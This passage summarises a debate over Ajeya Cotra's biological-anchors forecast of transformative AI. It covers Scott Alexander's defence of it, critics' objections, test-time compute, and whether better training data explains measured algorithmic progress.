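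Alexander thinks the choice of anchors mattered little because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the one based on a human brain doing tasks that take hours to days barely changes the forecast. One critical reply objects that a bad method is still bad if its estimates cancel out. It argues that the computation in worms has no bearing on how people evolved, so including it should have made readers doubt the other estimates too. Eliezer Yudkowsky had also distrusted the anchors from the start and expected a new approach to make such calculations irrelevant.

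They also disagree about whether such a change has happened. The same reply attributes much of the recent progress to test-time compute (letting a model reason for longer before it answers). Alexander considers this relevant but too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky expected. Another commenter partly defended Cotra, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

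Alexander's correction changes the estimate of how quickly effective compute becomes available. It doesn't change the anchors, which estimate how much compute a transformative model needs. Nobody can check the anchors properly until such a model exists, so the more plausible date that results from the correction isn't evidence that they were right.

Human data may account for some of what Alexander calls algorithmic progress, though it has no part in his explanation. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count anything that lets a model reach the same performance with less computation, and better training text can do that. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* quotes a fairly small-scale study of open training recipes, one from each year between 2019 and 2025. The study attributes most of the improvement to data rather than to changes in the models. If the same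 is true of the largest models, part of the threefold yearly gain came from choosing and preparing text better, and people wrote much of that text.
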